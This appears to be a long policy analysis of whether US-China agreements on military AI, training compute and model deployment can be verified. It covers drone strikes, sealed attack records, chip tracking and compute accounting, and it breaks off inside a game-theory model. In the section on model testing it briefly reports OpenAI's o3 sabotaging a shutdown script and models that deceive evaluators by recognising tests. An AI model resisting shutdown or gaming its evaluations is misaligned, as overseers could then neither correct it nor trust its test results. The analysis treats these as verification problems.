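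The INF Treaty is one of Vaynman's examples. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, whose popularity had fallen after Iran-Contra and whose party had lost ground in the 1986 midterms. That December the two governments signed the treaty, which included extensive inspections. Vaynman also examines agreements between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Egypt, so her argument isn't based only on the Cold War superpowers.

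Trump rejected guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November, and his party has just lost both houses of Congress. Chinese officials cannot be sure what he will want next year or who will replace him in 2029. American officials can see fewer signs of what Beijing will want, although the Communist Party is due to hold a congress in 2027 that could change its leadership.

This does not mean that an AI agreement is coming. Vaynman describes an average effect, and arms control remains rare even in unsettled times. An upheaval that brought an openly hostile leader to power would make the rival more certain of hostile intentions and could prevent an agreement. Governments that expect cheating also need strong monitoring, and no tested system exists for checking how a rival uses its AI models. A rule on cyberattacks, targeting or the pace of research could therefore fail even if both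 governments became more hopeful.

Hedging looks more promising where the two governments already want roughly the same thing. They could write the human role in nuclear and military decisions into a joint text, define what "major" means, and agree to tell each other if their policies change. Beijing has good reason to want this before Trump leaves office, because the next president may not feel bound by a statement Bessent made on television.

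## Can a rival tell whether a person controls a military AI system?

If Washington and Beijing agreed in writing to the human role in military decisions that Bessent described, neither could reliably check in advance that the other was complying. Inspecting a weapon reveals almost nothing about whether a person decides when it fires, and new software can remove the need for that decision. After an attack, good records could show that someone gave the order to fire, but not that they understood what they were attacking. Human control of nuclear command would be even harder to check, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command system.

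### The same weapon, with or without a person

The operator of a remotely controlled drone watches its video feed, picks a target and gives the command to attack. In an autonomous drone, a program picks the target and starts the attack by comparing the camera's images with patterns it learned in training. Either way, the drone needs a camera, a computer and a warhead. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that a weapon might find, track and rank targets by itself, then wait for a person to approve the attack. Changing a software setting could be enough to remove that wait.

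Even analysts who have a drone's wreckage can disagree about whether a person controlled it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous, since intercepted ones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says operators can take manual control through a mobile phone network. Both may be right if they describe different versions of the drone.

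The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists yet for algorithms. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that all experts would accept the results as conclusive.

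### One strike and three observers

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. People had programmed it to go to that station, but software on board picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

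The table shows what three outsiders could probably establish about a strike like this. One watches it with radar and radio receivers, another inspected the drone at its base a week earlier, and the third examines the wreckage.

| Question | Observer during the strike | Inspector beforehand | Investigator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the petrol station? | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a person, if the flight plan survives |
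| Who chose the exact target? | Perhaps software, if there is no sign of a pilot | Only what the software could do that day | Probably software, if the code is readable |
| Could anyone have called off the attack? | Probably not, if there is no radio link | Depends on whether the drone has a link | Depends on whether the drone had a link |
| Did anyone know civilians were nearby? | Unknown | Unknown | Only the attacker's own records could show this |

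The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This ruled out a pilot using radio, but some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, and others fly to fixed coordinates without selecting a target. The code was stronger evidence, because Ukrainian officials said it listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. They could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it, but investigators cannot count on finding unencrypted code in other drones.

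The evidence also comes mainly from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed journalists two similar drones that had failed to explode. But Meduza (2026), a Russian news site that summarised the report, noted that the report did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Even if these facts are right, it is unclear whether a person controlled the strike. People chose the petrol station, so they were "involved", the word Bessent used for the November understanding. Sari (2026), a working paper from the University of Exeter, sets a stricter test. The law requires an attacker to verify a target, which means gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful and singling out the specific person or object. An attacker cannot finish verifying the target when switching on an autonomous weapon, because nobody yet knows which object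 the weapon will select. Before anyone could investigate whether a person had done what was required, negotiators would have to decide which of these steps a person must perform.

### Approving a target and judging it

Two officers might each press a button to approve a strike. One has ten minutes, the original video and the authority to refuse. The other has eight seconds and a screen that labels a building "military". Only the first officer has a real chance to decide, but an outside observer would see the same missile in both cases.

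On the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, in February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. The Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. Wan and colleagues, citing an investigation by Military Times, say the likely cause was old data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which still classified the site as a military compound. They say the people involved deferred to the system. If that is right, the strike would have complied with a rule that merely required human involvement.

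People often accept a computer's answer without questioning it, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, also describes the opposite problem, in which people reject good advice because it came from an algorithm. Requiring a person to approve each target does not prevent either problem.

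Gubrud and Altmann propose a much tougher standard. The commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, without relying on a machine's assessment. Otherwise, the commander must hold fire. This would give human control a clear meaning, but it would also forbid much of what armies want from AI, because its main attraction is that it can sort through more images than people can. The two governments might more easily accept a minimum time for each decision and a requirement to show the operator the original image.

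### Rules on what outsiders can see

States could avoid the question of control by limiting features that are visible from outside, such as a weapon's size, range or time in the air. A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be the easiest rule to check. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up.

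A limit on flying time is more realistic, and it would reduce the harm a badly behaved program could do. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes can reach about 2,000 square kilometres around its launch site. If it can fly for an hour, that area is 16 times as large. Inspectors could estimate flying time from the size of the battery or fuel tank, which would reveal little that a rival could not learn from a captured drone.

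These limits would not prove who chose the target. They also have to apply to every drone of a given type, including those with a careful human pilot, or a rival would again have to work out which drones a person controls. Rules about where weapons may operate must be equally broad. If two governments banned only *autonomous* attacks near a port, the victim of an attack there would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous. A ban on all drone attacks near the port would be easier to enforce but would restrict both armed forces more.

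States could also regulate visible behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, including how armed ones should signal that they are about to use more force. Another navy could see whether a ship kept its distance without knowing what software it ran. This is the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and it would probably suit the seas around China better than a rule about who controls each boat.

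### Inspecting design and tests

An inspector might read a weapon's software, ask how its developers trained it and watch trials. This might show what one version could do on the day of the visit, but the owner could install a different version soon afterwards. Altmann thinks armed forces would consider such an inspection far too intrusive, because someone who understands a weapon's software may also learn how to defeat the weapon.

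Lamberth and Scharre discuss two ways around the second problem. Monitoring devices could report any change to the software, or engineers could build the permitted program permanently into the hardware. With monitoring, a routine update just before a war might look like preparation to break the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that chips in drones could one day enforce agreed rules, but leaves open whether anyone can translate arms control commitments into rules that a chip could check. A ban on flying beyond a set line would be fairly easy to translate, unlike a requirement to respect human judgment.

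Testing is another source of evidence. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need large test programmes that would be hard to hide. The war in Ukraine makes this less certain. CSIS describes Russian engineers and volunteers developing drones in small workshops, and the state then mass-producing those that work in battle. Ukraine says Russia has been testing self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. These tests were poorly hidden because some of the drones came down intact on Ukrainian territory, but a country at peace would test on its own ranges.

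Test results may also be weak evidence of how a system will behave in war. Stop Killer Robots warns that realistic simulations can indicate how simple autonomous weapons will behave but are not a reliable test of complex ones. Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that military AI in general is more sensitive to its surroundings than older weapons and more likely to surprise its users.

A less intrusive option would build on the legal reviews that many states already have to conduct before adopting a new weapon. Governments usually keep these reviews secret, but Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that governments experienced in conducting them could share their methods. A rival would then learn what questions the lawyers ask, but not the answers for any particular weapon.

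### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to stop trying to prove in advance that a weapon cannot act alone, and to check afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. It would work like this:

1. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon keeps its own record.
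2. A program turns each record into a *hash*, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. Tamper-resistant devices at the control station and on the weapon store the hashes with the time. The station also sends its code to the weapon straight after the attack, as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the government keeps the records themselves.
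5. If the organisation later investigates the attack, it asks for the record, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

A match would show that the record had not changed since the attack, and the times would show whether the command came before the shot. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so Russia could not have produced matching codes for it. If Russia had belonged to such a scheme, the missing codes would have been strong evidence of a breach. For the same reason, the scheme would rule out drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio link.

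The records would be weaker evidence of judgment. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person. But the records would show how long the operator had to decide and what was on the screen. An approval after two seconds is probably a formality, although a two-minute pause does not prove that anyone was thinking carefully.

The hashes would be useless to a spy, but the full records could reveal what a drone's cameras can see and how its crews work. Altmann suggests waiting to release them until the information no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months and not much more than a year. Gubrud and Altmann would also let a government disclose only selected details. A single hash can confirm only a complete record, so disclosing details selectively would probably require separate hashes for the video, the commands and the identity codes.

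Investigators could choose which attacks to examine at random or in response to suspicions. Altmann's examples of suspicious signs are reactions that seem too fast for a person and swarms that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could direct. Random selection may matter more than it appears to, because it would spare governments from having to accuse anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no member had ever done so.

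Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record attacks by remotely controlled weapons. That is plausible for large drones but less so for cheap ones. CSIS reports that Russia plans to build about 130,000 drones a year by 2030, and the 2013 proposal would require every remotely operated weapon to be registered. Engineers would also have to develop and test the whole system, including its resistance to cheating.

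Because the United States and China are not at war, they have no attacks on each other to investigate, so the records could not show how either would behave on the first day of a conflict. A check that takes months would also come too late to calm a crisis. The two governments could still try the method in exercises. Altmann thinks secure records could help build confidence before any treaty exists, if both sides trusted an intermediary to hold the hashes.

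### Telling each other the rules

The easiest step would be for each government to describe its procedures. The United States has published its directive on autonomy in weapons, which Persi Paoli and colleagues call the first of its kind and credit with influencing other countries' positions. A rival can learn from a published directive what officers are supposed to do and who is responsible. Other governments can also make a more specific complaint if an attack appears to break it.

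General language about human control would not help much. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the American directive for requiring a human operator to "select" targets without making clear whether the operator had to mark each one or could say "go". *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that major powers endorse similar principles for military AI but are likely to apply them differently. China's 2022 position paper, for instance, is less specific than the American principles.

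A useful exchange of information would cover how many targets one operator may approve in an hour, what the operator sees and who can stop an attack. Armies will be reluctant to share these details because they show how fast a force can fight. Sealed records could later show whether the descriptions were true, so the two measures would be more useful together than separately.

### Nuclear command

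A government that allowed inspectors into its nuclear command system could show a rival how to stop it from retaliating. Checking the system's records after a nuclear launch would be too late to do much good. The 2024 US-China statement on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons therefore depends almost entirely on each government's word.

Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight of any kind. They consider such agreements fragile, but a promise not to automate nuclear launch has an advantage. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems make nuclear threats more believable, which gives a government a reason to want one. But the system could strengthen a threat only if the enemy knew about it, so a government that built one for this purpose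 would have to break its promise openly.

The same argument does not apply to the stages before a launch decision. The 2024 statement leaves these stages out, and a government might secretly automate them to save time. In 2022 the United States addressed part of this problem by promising human involvement in all actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the 2024 statement "much simpler" and describes it as a sign of shared intent rather than an agreement. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises an earlier attempt to require human involvement in any nuclear launch for not mentioning AI advisers.

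The gap may grow as nuclear and conventional systems become more connected. Fujimoto and Benz note that a 2022 Pentagon strategy aims to link nuclear command to a wider network in which AI helps organise information for commanders. Advisers to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, are concerned that keeping a person in the loop may be necessary but not enough (NTI, 2025).

Governments have not agreed on what a promise of human control means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

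The United States and China could commit to human control of military AI without inspections. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a formal commitment to effective human control and technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. The two countries could also tell each other whether they require an independent check on AI warnings. Neither could verify the other's answer, and both would keep the details of their sensors and communications secret. But a public commitment would make automation harder to introduce at home, since any official who proposed it would be asking the president to break a promise to a nuclear rival.

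## Can limits on training and deploying AI models be checked?

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a promise to keep weapons under human control, because the largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Rival governments could start counting those chips now if they let each other's inspectors in. Checking how a country uses a finished model is much harder. Engineers have designed ways to record how models are used and are trying some of them on a few servers, but nobody has shown that they would work against a government determined to cheat.

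### Estimating the size of a training run

Inspectors can estimate how much a data centre has computed and compare the result with the work its owner reports, a method known as *compute accounting*. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ (a million billion) calculations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of the maximum. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

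10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ calculations.

If two governments had banned training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, the inspectors could conclude that nobody had carried out a banned run at the data centre that month, because it would have taken the whole data centre about ten months. If the limit were 10²⁵, the inspectors would need to know how the chips had been used, because the data centre could do about that many calculations in a month. The company might report that it had used 40% of its chips for training and the rest to answer customers' questions. The training would then come to 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, well below the limit, but the inspectors would have to check the report.

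The estimate also depends on how efficiently the company uses its chips. If it got 50% of their maximum performance, the total would be a quarter higher. Even a 10% error equals the work of 1,000 chips.

Even a perfect estimate would not show what the company did with the model afterwards, whether that was diagnosing diseases or breaking into a foreign power grid. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion calculations for each word, or part of a word, that it reads or writes. A hacking operation that used ten million words would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or one five-millionth of the number used in the training run. One of the company's chips could do that in under an hour and a half.

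### Finding and counting the chips

Satellites can photograph the construction of data centres, chip factories and power lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could use such images for verification within a year. But the images probably won't show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary computers. Electricity data has a similar weakness. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips would draw 14 megawatts if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and many factories draw that much too.

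Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory. They could later visit data centres, look for a random sample of the registered chips, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry and inspections would take less than a year to set up. Finding the millions of AI chips already in use would be harder, because nobody has kept a central record of them. China makes some of its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

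*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of AI audit, which adds short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible. Even so, of the eight proposals for international control that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification by the chips themselves.

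The United States could try some of these methods without a treaty, since it already wants to know where its exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. Officials could also ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip. Experience with export controls could then help governments design checks for a wider agreement.

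Chips might eventually report their own location. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Responses to several servers would narrow down the chip's location, though probably not to a single building. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to develop, mainly because each chip needs a secret key that nobody can extract and use elsewhere.

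### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, divides the whole job into four tasks. Inspectors must check that:

- the owner's reports are accurate
- the reported work follows the rules
- known data centres do no other large-scale work
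- no large group of chips is missing from the reports

An agreement is only as reliable as the weakest of these checks. The RAND researchers describe six methods, which they call layers because each could in principle cover all four tasks and back up the others.

| Layer | What it could establish | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Better security, and perhaps new chips |
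| Recorders on network cables | Whether data traffic fits the reported work | Methods of analysis, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version |
| Power meters and repeated samples of work | Whether the reported work took place and accounts for the chips' time | Sensors, secure computers and research |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Legal protection and safe contact with inspectors |
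| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Little that large states do not already have |

The first layer relies on *attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed record of what it ran. Secure boot would restrict the chip to approved system software, so that the owner could not simply turn the recording off. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program examine a model without showing its weights to the people running the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

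Existing chips may not be secure enough to support a treaty. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features. If a flaw were in the hardware itself, governments might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The second layer uses separate devices to record the data that chips exchange. Recording every exchange would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. This would need far fewer devices and would not require the two countries to agree on a processor they both trust.

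The third layer combines power readings with repeating parts of the training. For example, a company might report that it saved a model after 40,000 steps of training and again after 40,100. Inspectors could load the first version onto a secure computer, run the reported data through the same 100 steps, and see whether they got the second version. Repeating a random 1% of the run would take only about 1% of the computing. The power readings would help show whether the chips had done work that the company left out of its report.

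The last three layers depend on people. Inspectors could show employees part of the company's report and ask whether it was true. Regular private meetings would make it harder for a government to stop staff from speaking. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would probably have many potential witnesses. It is hard to predict how many would talk, especially to a foreign rival. The number of witnesses will also fall as AI takes over more of the development work.

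### Which methods are ready?

The RAND researchers, like Scher and Thiergart, think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little new technology, although Scher and Thiergart are more confident that these methods would work. Both groups also think the more technical methods need substantial research before a government could rely on them.

The RAND researchers differ more with Scher and Thiergart on what to do in the meantime. The RAND researchers look for methods that would work against a determined government, so they treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their most practical suggestion is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips in a group could exchange data quickly, but the group's connection to the outside would be just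 fast enough to send and receive text, and too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

A limit on connection speed would restrict the training of large models but still allow models to run, so it could support a pause in training while existing services continued. It would also hinder some permitted work, such as analysing video. If developers found ways to train models over slower connections, the limit would have to be lowered.

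*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that with a serious effort they could verify rules on training and deployment in data centres within a few years. The effort so far has been small. RAND researchers found that the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *flexHEG*, one of the most discussed technologies, received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024.

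### Chips that both countries could trust

A flexHEG would put a small, secure processor beside an AI chip and seal both in a case. The processor could record what the chip did or stop it from doing certain things. Opening the case would destroy the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce in large numbers and fit to existing chips. Building the same protection into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years.

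Neither the United States nor China would trust a processor designed by the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the two countries could design one together and justify each design choice to each other. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors gave different results. The countries would still need a sealed case that both trusted.

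Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. They might take apart one device in every thousand to see whether it matched the agreed design. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but with ten altered devices the chance would be only 1%. Missing ten altered devices would be tolerable under a limit on large training runs, but not under a rule meant to prevent a single copy of a model from escaping.

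A processor that can stop an AI chip can also enforce a rule, for instance by shutting the chip down when its licence expires. Neither government is likely to welcome a device that might let the other switch off its data centres. A version that only kept records would probably be easier for both to accept.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. The company in the example could then train it in 30 days with about 370 of its chips instead of 10,000. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips further.

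The two governments could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, including many belonging to universities and ordinary businesses. The RAND researchers doubt that governments can hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the newest models, to give countries time to understand the dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

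Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or the large experiments that lead to cheaper training methods. The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. But limits on research would be harder to check, because people can develop ideas in much less space than a data centre takes up.

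The size of a training run is also becoming a less reliable sign of how dangerous a model is. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future risk to come from further training of existing models, or from giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. A limit on the first, largest stage of training would not cover either of these.

### What a deployment rule needs

Inspectors checking a rule on deployment need to know which model ran, where, and what it was doing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that would record every job, arguing that it is not enough to know how much computing went into training or how a company divided its chips between training and use.

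The model is the easiest part to identify. A company could give inspectors a hash of the approved model's weights, the same kind of code that Gubrud and Altmann would use to protect records of drone attacks. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the company's jobs with the approved model and check whether the answers match. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an honest company's results might not match, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software can predict the rounding and reproduce the answers exactly.

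Checking where a model runs is manageable if every copy stays in a few monitored data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave, then watching those buildings closely. This would work only for closed models. Many leading Chinese models are open, and once people have downloaded the weights, no inspector can find every copy. A rule about where or how people may use a published model is therefore almost impossible to verify.

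The purpose of a job is hardest to establish. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a banned task the most difficult violation. A power station's owner and an attacker could send identically worded requests to find weaknesses in its software. The model's actions would be better evidence than the request. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that AI systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. If the records showed that the model then connected to a foreign power company's network, inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

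Under Cankaya's system, the records would stay in the data centre. Devices on the network cables would turn each job into a hash and send the inspectors only the hashes. Later, the inspectors would choose some jobs at random, and the company would enter the full records of those jobs into a computer with no outside connection. That computer would output only the answer to a question both sides had agreed on, such as whether an approved model had produced the result.

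Random checks are much better at finding common violations than rare ones. If inspectors examined one job in a thousand, and a company had run 5,000 banned jobs, they would have a 99% chance of selecting at least one. If the company had run only one banned job, they would have a 0.1% chance of selecting it, even though that job might cause a disaster. Inspectors would also have to recognise that a job they selected was banned.

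False alarms could be a serious problem too. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of jobs a day. Even if it were wrong only once in a million checks, it would produce several false alarms a day. The two governments would have to learn from trials which errors were common, and agree in advance how to investigate the rest.

The table applies these methods to four possible rules. The last column is an inference from the evidence above.

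| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Could they do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | How much each large data centre computed, and that none is missing | Roughly, with good access |
| Test a model before deploying it | That the tested and deployed models are the same | In a cooperative trial, but not against a determined state |
| Wait 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one | That none of the company's research used the new model | No |
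| No AI-run attacks on power grids | What the model did and for whom | No |

To check the waiting rule, inspectors would need records of nearly all of a company's internal use of the model, which outsiders can't otherwise see. They might be able to check a weaker rule that banned only large-scale use in research, since such use would occupy many chips.

All this applies to data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons, face "severe political challenges".

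### What tests of a model can show

An agreement might require each country to test its models for dangerous abilities and not to deploy any that fail. Confidential computing could help show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The test results would still be imperfect evidence of how the model behaves in use.

Testers can try only a small fraction of the tasks that users will give a model. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. If testers gave it 1,000 tasks, they would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then gave it ten million, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times.

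Small changes in instructions can also change a model's behaviour substantially. OpenAI's o3, for example, sabotaged its shutdown script far less often when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. A user might connect a model to tools that the testers never tried, or train it further. Cankaya therefore wants companies to report the software and instructions used with a model, along with its weights.

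A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. China's latest AI safety framework lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (2026). If a model can do this, it might pass a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that even with secure equipment, testing methods may be too immature to establish many of the properties governments care about.

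A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model gives testers working instructions for a biological weapon, it has that ability, whatever it does in other tests. A rule against releasing any model that fails a specified test is therefore easier to apply than one that requires models to be safe. The two governments would first need to agree on the tests, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected could help them do so.

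### Trials in 2026

Engineers have begun testing parts of these systems on real hardware. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute that uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The project is meant to show where the chips are, how their owner is using them and which model they have loaded.

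The trial has an independent team of attackers. The institute decides how to attack the system and does not show Lucid the plan in advance. Both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. The project is due to last 18 months.

Lucid acknowledges that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody yet knows how to extend it from 16 chips to 100,000, and it cannot detect undeclared chips. It is still more informative than another design on paper, because the attackers may find weaknesses the designers missed.

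*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a second trial. Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of newer Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the work. Amodo hopes the system will support claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference" or "this model has passed certain tests". Amodo's review of the field, which Lucid summarises, found good progress on the underlying algorithms but not on secure installation, physical security or audits. The review also found that nobody had begun to attack systems that check work by repeating it.

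The field of AI verification is small but growing. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders can get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examined how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that each could check. It found that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A joint trial on a few servers would be a sensible next step, since each country could test the system by attacking it before relying on it.

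### Evaluators inside American companies

American companies have given some outsiders much closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

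Evaluators who work inside a company can examine a model while it is still in training and see how staff use it before release, a kind of deployment that outside testing misses. They can also ask follow-up questions, which a chip's signed record doesn't allow. But they have this access because the companies invited them.

The US government has its own testing programme. Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a federal agency, CAISI, test their models before release. The agency had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but did not disclose which models it had tested. China would learn little from such tests unless the US published more.

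China has stronger legal powers, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese company while it develops a model. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service and require a security assessment before launch. Under the safety framework, developers should also check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance.

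Neither arrangement would satisfy a rival. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reports by developers do not replace outside oversight, and Washington would hardly consider an evaluator chosen by Beijing an outsider. The RAND researchers mention one compromise, a verification office that employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The American companies' experience could help such an office decide what its staff may see, who may censor their reports and how quickly they can publish, but either government might still refuse to let them in.

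## Why can better monitoring make an agreement harder to reach?

Inspectors who check whether a country is keeping an agreement can also learn how to attack that country. Two governments may therefore fail to agree even when both want a limit and know how to check it, because one side needs more access than the other can safely give. Political scientists call this the *transparency-security trade-off*. Better monitoring makes agreement easier when it reveals more only about compliance, but it can make agreement harder when it also reveals more about everything else.

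### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the problem with two states. State B could secretly build weapons. State A can watch from outside, with spies and satellites, or ask B to let inspectors in. Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates it, arms in response, or attacks. All of this wastes resources, so both would gain from a deal in which B limits its arms and A gives it better terms in return.

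The deal has to meet two conditions. Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. An attempt costs B an amount k, and δ measures how much the next period matters compared with this one. The *transparency condition* is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here S is what A and B would together lose if the deal collapsed, N is what B could expect once armed, and P is what B could expect if A caught and punished it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if its monitors spot the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and B starts using its new strength to bargain.

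The *security condition*, slightly rearranged, is

W(τ) + [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

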